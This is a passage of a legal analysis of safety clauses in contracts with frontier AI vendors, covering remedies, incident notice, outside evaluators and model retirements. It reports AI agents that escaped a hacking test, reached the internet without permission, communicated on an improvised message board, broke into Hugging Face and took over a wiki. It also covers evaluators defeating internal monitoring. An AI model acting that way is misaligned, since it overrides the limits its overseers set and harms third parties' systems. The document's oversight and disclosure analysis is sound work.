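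Termination with a refund does not require the buyer to prove loss. But the buyer would have to replace a model its staff may use all day, so the vendor may doubt that the buyer would terminate.

Release from the minimum commitment can be more useful, particularly if the buyer can keep using the model and pay only for what it uses. The vendor would lose guaranteed revenue and have to compete for the account every month. Because the buyer would lose almost nothing by using the release, the vendor has more reason to believe that the buyer would use it.

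The parties could also agree on a sum payable for each breach. California law presumes such a clause valid in a commercial contract unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the contract was signed. The amount must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated. A court would probably refuse to enforce a $5 million payment for a late report. A $150,000 payment should be much easier to enforce if it is based on a written estimate of what the buyer would spend on doing its own testing of the model and preparing to switch vendors.

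A buyer with no measurable loss has a stronger case for a court order, because courts order performance when money would be an inadequate remedy. The duty must also be specific. A judge could order Anthropic to publish an analysis or run a named test, but not to keep risk "acceptable". A judge would hesitate to take a model away from millions of users at one customer's request, so an order is most useful before a release.

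For most buyers, release from the minimum commitment is probably the best main remedy, with a court order reserved for specific duties to test or publish.

### An example from breach to exit

An insurer signs a three-year order form with Anthropic on January 1, 2027. The insurer commits to $3.6 million and pays $1.2 million in advance each January. Under the form's safety term, Anthropic must publish a full catastrophic-risk analysis of every new model by the release date and send the insurer a signed certificate within seven days.

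If Anthropic doesn't publish the analysis by the release date, it can cure the breach only by withdrawing the model within five days of the insurer's notice and keeping it off sale until it publishes the analysis. Otherwise the insurer may end the contract, receive a refund and an agreed sum of $150,000, and owe no future payments. The table compares how the dispute would proceed under this clause and under Anthropic's ordinary thirty-day cure period.

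| Date in 2027 | With the ordinary cure period | With the negotiated cure rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Anthropic releases a model without the full analysis | The same |
| March 8 | The certificate is due, but none arrives | The same |
| March 19 | Anthropic replies that its system card is enough, and the insurer gives notice of breach | The same |
| March 24 | The cure period continues | Anthropic's time to withdraw the model ends |
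| March 25 | The cure period continues | The insurer gives notice that it will leave on June 30 |
| April 12 | Anthropic publishes the analysis and cures the breach | Publication doesn't affect the insurer's right to leave |
| June 30 | The insurer remains bound | The contract ends |

Under the ordinary cure period, the public would have used the model for six weeks without the analysis, and the insurer would still owe $2.4 million for 2028 and 2029. Under the negotiated rule, the insurer gets back $600,000 for the second half of 2027, receives the agreed $150,000 and owes nothing for later years, so it pays a net $450,000 for six months of service.

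SB 53 would probably not have helped the insurer. The law lets a developer publish its risk summaries in a system card, so Anthropic's reply could fully answer a claim under D.1 without satisfying a clause that requires a full analysis.

The insurer's main risk is that an arbitrator later decides the system card met the contract's definition of a full analysis. The insurer would then have ended the contract without cause and could face a claim for up to $3 million in refunded and future fees. The 45 days of informal talks would also delay arbitration until May 3.

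The order form should therefore waive the talks for safety disputes and require a ruling within 60 days of the notice to leave, in this case by May 24. The insurer would know the result five weeks before its exit. The order form could also provide that if the insurer loses, its notice lapses and the contract continues.

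## Notice of incidents, tested on the Mixpanel breach and the cryptography findings

Frontier vendors already promise to notify business customers of one kind of incident, a breach that exposes personal data the customer has entrusted to them. This promise is in the data processing addendum, the contract document that covers how the vendor handles personal data. A buyer can start from it when drafting a wider notice clause, but recent incidents have exposed gaps in what triggers notice and how soon the vendor must give it.

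### What the data addenda promise

In the addendum that took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI (2025) agrees to notify a customer of a personal data breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. The addendum sets no deadline in hours, unlike OpenAI's agreements with California State University and the US government, which set a 72-hour deadline.

The duty extends to breaches at OpenAI's suppliers, but it covers only personal data that OpenAI processes on the customer's behalf. If an insurer uploads claim files, the duty covers the names in them. It may not cover the name and email address an employee used to open the insurer's account, because OpenAI arguably holds those for its own purposes. Anthropic also limits its addendum to personal data it processes on behalf of commercial customers, so account details raise the same question there.

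OpenAI's addendum doesn't specify what a notice must contain. It only requires OpenAI to give reasonable help with the customer's own legal duties. European law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a breach to tell its regulator, and the company can't say much without knowing whose data leaked.

### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its developer website. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had copied a dataset from its systems. (All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* dates the detection to November 8.) Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating and shared the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting affected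 organisations and users directly.

OpenAI said the attacker might have names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers, but not chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. It told customers to watch for phishing messages and turn on multi-factor authentication, but saw no need for them to change their passwords. On December 19 it corrected the notice to add that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

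Customers heard about the breach 17 days after Mixpanel discovered it, but only a day after OpenAI received the affected dataset. OpenAI didn't say when Mixpanel first warned it, so outsiders can't tell how long it had known of a possible breach. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it couldn't notify anyone until it knew whose data was involved. If the contract had required notice within 72 hours, it would still have been unclear when the 72 hours began, unless the contract defined when OpenAI "becomes aware" of a breach.

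The contractual promise of notice may not have applied, because the leaked details were customer account data that OpenAI had collected for its own analytics. OpenAI notified people anyway, but a buyer shouldn't depend on that and should ask it to extend the notice duty to account data.

Customers may need to act even when no personal data leaks. In 2026 an attack on TanStack, a supplier of software components, affected the keys OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine. Passwords and API keys were safe, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, but Mac users had to update their apps by June 12 to keep them working. A notice clause should therefore cover any security incident that requires the customer to act.

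### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company never intended to release. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the data addendum gave customers no right to be notified. A safety-incident clause would have given them that right, because OpenAI had lost control of its models.

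It is less clear when a 72-hour notice period would have started. The table gives five possible start dates and the deadline for each. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

| Possible start of the clock | Notice due |
|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | By June 3 |
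| June 27: a monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue | June 30 |
| July 5: OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | July 8 |
| July 19: a new alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity | July 22 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | July 23 |

OpenAI met the last two deadlines and missed the first three, all of which fell before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June 27 alert. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using it in May. If a clause counts its deadline from when "the vendor" becomes aware of an incident, it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

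A notice in June, before the intrusion, could have told customers that agents were getting around limits on their internet access. A company whose own agents ran on a related model might then have tightened their permissions. Hugging Face would have benefited only if it was a customer or the news became public. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counts ten days between the hack and OpenAI's explanation.

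### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

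The companies also supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers that uses different mathematics. They had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027.

A clause limited to dangerous behaviour, loss of control, theft and misuse wouldn't have required notice of the cryptography findings. As far as the companies disclosed, the models did what their researchers asked, and nobody stole or misused them. A buyer who wanted to hear about such findings would need a separate clause requiring the vendor to report dangerous discoveries.

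If that duty had come with a 72-hour deadline and required full details, each vendor would have had to tell thousands of customers about an unfixed weakness in the internet's security. That would have been a mistake, because some recipient would probably have leaked the notice and shown attackers which algorithm to target. The details would have helped customers mainly in deciding which systems to move first, since the remedy is a move to post-quantum cryptography regardless.

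A vague notice can also do harm. The US government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2, three days before the companies explained them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes a "messy and confusing" process. Before the companies' explanation, people online speculated that common encryption was broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

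But silence also leaves customers less time to prepare. The companies point out that other laboratories are advancing and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Early discovery helps only if defenders hear about the weaknesses. The best compromise is probably to send customers protective advice, without technical details, as soon as the authorities agree. In December, an explanation on the day of the government's announcement would have spared customers three days of rumours. The vendor might as well publish this advice, since a message to thousands of companies won't stay private.

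The details can come out sooner when nobody depends on the weak system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

### What vendors must report to authorities

Customers might hope to rely on reports that the law already requires. The table compares three sets of rules as of early December 2026.

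| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay. The code's deadlines include five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
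| To whom | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if life is in danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

California has opened a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act applies only to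 models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York.

The American definition of an incident is narrow. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

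Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably met none of these tests. Nobody was hurt, and they thought the link to a future catastrophe would be especially hard to show. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* went further, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke deception. In any case, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

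European law has a different gap, because its reporting duty starts only once a developer puts a model on the market. According to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the model mainly responsible for that breach was never on the market. OpenAI did file a European report on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the code sets no obvious deadline for reporting an incident without measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5.

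None of these rules requires a report to customers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The state will instead publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. IRMI explains that only the attorney general can enforce New York's RAISE Act, so customers can't sue under it.

A buyer could ask the vendor to notify it within a day of filing any such report. This would take the vendor little effort, and California's confidentiality rule wouldn't prevent it, because the rule restricts only what the state releases. But the definitions are so narrow that customers would rarely receive a notice.

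OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan that covers more than the incidents the law makes reportable. Under the plan, staff consider whether to contact anyone else, including under voluntary commitments. OpenAI could add customer notice to that step. In September 2026, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. These disclosures are voluntary, so a buyer would need a contract clause to be sure of future ones.

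### A workable clause

A buyer could define a safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights.
- A model gains access to the internet, or to other people's systems, that the vendor had denied it.
- A model deceives the vendor to defeat its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.
- Someone uses a model to cause serious harm.

The first three events wouldn't require any harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, offers similar wording that counts access to weights and loss of control without requiring an injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads it as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. Customers who were notified of every such escape would soon stop reading the notices, so the vendor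 could put escapes in which the model never left its own network into a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports and slower deadlines for many events.

The notice period needs an outer limit that doesn't depend on when senior staff understood the problem. A contract could say, "Vendor will notify Customer within 72 hours of confirming a Safety Incident, and in any event within ten days after its staff first observed the incident or a supplier first warned of it." Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to disclose its agents' internet access by about June 10, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the same limit applied to data breaches, OpenAI's Mixpanel notice would have been on time only if Mixpanel first warned it on or after November 16.

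Vendors would object that one engineer's observation shouldn't put the whole company in breach, but ten days is long enough for staff to pass a concern upwards, and the deadline would give the vendor a reason to make sure they do. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI has already begun introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

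The first notice can be short. A report under SB 53 includes the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A customer also needs to know which services are affected, whether the danger continues and what it should do. A later report could cover the questions that Arnold and Llerena raise, such as how the vendor detected the incident, how long that took and whether there were earlier signs. OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face 36 days after disclosing its role, so a 45-day deadline for the later report seems achievable. The clause should let the vendor correct honest mistakes without penalty, because otherwise the vendor will wait until it is certain of every detail.

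The customer should keep a notice confidential until the vendor publishes the information or 90 days have passed. It should still be free to tell its regulators, insurers and advisers, as well as its own customers who rely on the model, if they agree to the same secrecy. Confidentiality matters more if the vendor's shares are publicly traded, because US securities rules restrict selective disclosure of important information to investment firms, among others, but make an exception for recipients who expressly agree to keep it confidential. The clause should also state that a notice is not an admission of fault.

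Finally, the clause needs an exception for coordinated disclosure, which means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI generally reports flaws in other companies' software privately to the maker or to an emergency response team. The Hugging Face agents exploited unknown flaws in other companies' software. Publishing the details immediately could have endangered those companies' users, but OpenAI could still have told customers that its models had escaped.

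The vendor should therefore be able to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should disclose the incident itself unless a government agency asks it in writing to wait. Each delay should end immediately if attackers begin to use the flaw, and otherwise after 90 days unless the agency or the software maker renews the request. A senior officer should record when and why the delay began, and customers should receive that record afterwards. A government might object to releasing exact dates, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still withholding theirs, so the buyer could accept the month instead.

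For discoveries like the December findings, the contract need only require the vendor to give protective advice as soon as the authorities allow it. A buyer could also ask for that advice no later than the day the vendor starts to protect its own systems, unless the government asks the vendor in writing to wait.

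## Access for outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can read independent audits of the vendor's security but have no contractual right to an outside evaluation of how dangerous its models are. Section 5.2 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement entitles a customer to the most recent audit report once a year, on written request. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists similar reports, though the company's main terms don't entitle customers to them.

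### What a security audit covers

Anthropic's reports include a SOC 2 Type II, a common audit report for which an accounting firm checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor might pick twenty employees who left during the year and check how quickly the company closed their accounts, or confirm that engineers got approval before changing live systems. OpenAI describes its audits in similar terms.

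The audit is somewhat relevant to model theft, because the same controls may protect a model's weights. But OpenAI's agreement refers to controls "for the Services", so the audit may leave out research systems that hold unreleased models. The auditor also doesn't test what a model can do, so a vendor could pass while selling a model that gives detailed help with a pathogen or deceives its own developer.

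OpenAI also treats the report as confidential. A bank may show it to employees and contractors who need it, and to a regulator if the law requires it, but can't discuss it with other customers. A bank that requested the report in March couldn't demand another after an incident in April.

### Limits on customers' own tests

Customers could try to fill the gap by running their own tests on the model, but both vendors' usage policies restrict such tests, and section 3.3 of OpenAI's agreement also bans bypassing "safety mitigations". Testing whether a filter works requires trying to bypass it, so even a well-meant test could breach the contract.

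OpenAI's agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches section 3.3 loses that protection. The customer's liability would still be capped at twelve months' fees unless the customer was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that deliberately bypassing a safeguard was wilful.

A buyer's written permission to test should therefore name the accounts its testers may use and the subjects they may test, and state that these tests don't breach the agreement or justify a suspension. The vendor gives up little, because the testers would see only what any paying customer sees. That also means their tests can't show what happened during training, how the vendor uses unreleased models, or whether it noticed when one misbehaved. An evaluator needs access inside the company to answer those questions.

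### The access vendors granted in late 2026

OpenAI has let independent laboratories test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that evaluators needed its approval before publishing findings from pre-release tests.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Both companies had also pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

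Anthropic began by giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk team and includes company hardware and office space. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

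OpenAI took a more cautious approach in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scopes for METR and Goodfire.

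| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its results), and probably OpenAI's monitoring later | METR publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
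| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | One report. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
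| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

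Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That right is useful, but an employee who wanted to report a skipped test would probably hesitate to use a channel that passes through the employer.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most to a customer who wants early warning. Transluce will study at least one such model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will see only the results on released models, yet OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

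Narrow access can still be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after spending three weeks trying to defeat it.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work,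 and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

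The social ties are a fair concern, but METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic anyway. Anthropic's ability to end METR's access is a bigger concern, because today it would suffer only bad publicity for doing so. A customer contract could help. If customers with large minimum commitments could stop paying when METR lost access, ending that access would be much more expensive for Anthropic.

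### METR's October review

METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows what customers could learn from an outside evaluator. It covered only the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic published the report in August and raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it did know about.

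*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

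Anthropic's report says that the risk was low. The review adds that the main reason for this may not last, because each new model is more capable. A buyer about to sign a three-year contract might therefore ask for a right to leave if a later review no longer finds the risk low, or at least avoid a long minimum commitment. But the review says little about whether Claude will behave well in the buyer's own business, since much of the evidence concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models.

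The review predates METR's new access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would never hear of a review that a vendor had vetoed, so we can't conclude from one published review that veto rights are harmless.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A customer with a contract clause tied to Anthropic's safety framework could not have discovered this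 from its own use of Claude.

Outside access can also prompt a vendor to re-examine its own records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got into real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

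However, an evaluator's report covers only what the evaluator examined. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August report was that, for about eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' chats. The October review didn't cover the section on chemical and biological weapons, which contained that disclosure, so a clause that required only "an independent evaluation" could leave out the risk the buyer cares about most.

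### A right to receive reports

The least demanding clause would require the vendor to send customers every evaluator's report. If a report is already public, this only saves customers from having to look for it. The clause would be more useful if it also required the vendor to respond in writing to the main criticisms within 30 days. After the October review, for example, Anthropic would have had to tell customers whether it planned to strengthen its monitoring.

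Unpublished reports would tell customers more, but vendors have good reason to withhold them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. If thousands of customers could demand the private reports, the companies would share less with METR and the reports would soon leak.

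The bigger weakness is that a vendor who stops commissioning evaluations has no reports to send. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment early that year, but they haven't settled the details. A buyer who signed a three-year order form in January could receive a few reports in the first year and none after that.

### A duty to keep an evaluator engaged

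A stronger clause would require the vendor to retain an evaluator throughout the contract. It might read: "Vendor will at all times engage an Independent Evaluator with access to its frontier models, including internal-only models, and to the staff and records needed to assess the risks in Schedule B. The Independent Evaluator will publish its findings at least once a year. Vendor may redact trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable."

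One evaluator would satisfy this clause for every customer, so each additional customer who signs it would add almost nothing to the vendor's costs. The vendor also wouldn't have to show customers anything confidential. Anthropic's arrangement with METR probably comes close to meeting the clause already. OpenAI would have to broaden at least one of its agreements and make it last.

The buyer needs proof that evaluators actually get the access. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined, and to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The clause could require any evaluator to do the same every six months. It should also define independence, using Anthropic's criteria as a starting point, and specify who pays.

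The contract should require the vendor to give evaluators access rather than to get a good review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, an arbitrator couldn't easily decide whether a vendor had "passed". If a bad review released customers from their contracts, the vendor would also have a reason to choose a lenient evaluator or to redact heavily. The right to leave after a worse risk rating creates this same incentive, so a buyer who wants that right as well as outside access should require an evaluator the vendor can't replace without good cause.

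Evaluators are few, and they sometimes resign or run out of money, so the clause could give the vendor 90 days to find a replacement. After that, the customer's minimum commitment would pause until a new evaluator started work, and after 180 days the customer could leave with a refund. The clause should also give the vendor time to fix a dangerous flaw before the evaluator publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for this in September. Limiting the delay to 90 days would prevent the vendor from blocking publication indefinitely.

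### A right for the buyer to appoint an evaluator

A buyer who distrusts the vendor's choice of evaluator might want to send its own, much as some banks can audit their suppliers. This would give the buyer the most control but would be expensive. Apollo's pilot takes six people for four months, or two person-years. At $300,000 per person per year, the buyer would pay $600,000, which is more than a customer with a $500,000 contract pays for the model. If a hundred customers did the same, the vendor would have 600 outsiders with access to its most sensitive systems.

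Each outside evaluator would add to the security risk. All four intrusions that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended limits. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A firm that a customer hired for one assignment might well have weaker security than METR.

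Vendors would be right to refuse this clause to most customers. A workable version would apply only if the vendor had gone 90 days without a qualifying evaluator. Customers with the clause could then jointly nominate one organisation from a list that the vendor had already vetted for security, and share the cost. The vendor could avoid this by keeping its own evaluator in place.

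## Notice of model changes, tested on retirements and rerouted requests

A vendor can change the model a customer relies on by retiring a version, releasing a new version under the same name, altering the safeguards around the model, or accidentally introducing a fault. Any of these changes can make a customer's safety tests out of date, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods only for retirements.

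### Pinned versions and aliases

Customers specify a model by name in their code. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to a pinned version, which stays fixed until OpenAI retires it. The shorter name gpt-4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point at any version it chooses. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user lists the alias as pointing to the August 2024 version. If OpenAI pointed it at a newer version, customers using the alias would get a different model without changing their code.

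*The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter*, an engineer's blog post, therefore advises buyers to list pinned versions in the order form and to require notice before the vendor points an alias to a different version. It is harder to tell whether a name is pinned with Anthropic's recent models, because names such as claude-fable-5-2 contain no date. A buyer should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the name refers to a fixed release.

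Suppose a bank tests its customer-service assistant with 400 requests for help committing fraud, and the assistant refuses 396. That result describes the model, the filters that screen requests and the software that runs the model, as they were that day. A replacement model might refuse 399 or 350, and the bank won't know until it repeats the test. Pinning a version keeps only the model the same. The vendor can still change the filters or the software, so a promise to keep a pinned version available doesn't guarantee that the assistant will behave the same way.

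Repeating the tests has also become harder. A model's "temperature" setting controls how random its answers are, and testers often set it to zero to make repeated runs easier to compare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed this setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and that its newer models already rejected any value except the default. A customer now has to ask each question several times to tell a real change in the model from random variation.

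### Notice before a retirement

The table gives the published minimums as of early December 2026.

| Vendor | Published minimum | Is it a contractual duty? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews | Probably not, though a customer could argue that the documentation warranty covers it |
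| Anthropic's API | 60 days' notice for publicly released models | No, unless the customer negotiates it |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | 12 months' availability for generally available versions, plus six for existing customers | A published practice |
| Amazon's Bedrock | 12 months from launch to end of life | A published practice. Amazon's general promise of notice may not cover a single model |
| Google Cloud | Google sets its own dates for the Claude models it manages | Google's general promise of notice may not cover a single model |

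The Amazon figure comes from the engineer's blog post, and the Microsoft figure from Microsoft's documentation. Both are minimum lifetimes rather than notice periods. A twelve-month lifetime guarantees only about a month of use to a customer who adopts the model in its eleventh month. Microsoft's extra six months help, but Microsoft warns that some models have only a retirement date, without an earlier stage that closes them to new customers.

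Anthropic has shortened its notice period. In an older version of its *Model Deprecations* page, it promised at least six months' notice and, at launch, a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. It gave Claude Opus 3 users six months in June 2025, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 users only 76 days that August. Claude Opus 4.5 users got exactly 60 days when Anthropic announced on November 23, 2026 that it would retire the model on January 22. On the current page, Anthropic still lists dates before which it doesn't expect to retire each model, but calls them "tentative". A bank whose risk team needs three months to approve a new model would have had enough time under the old policy, but not under the new one.

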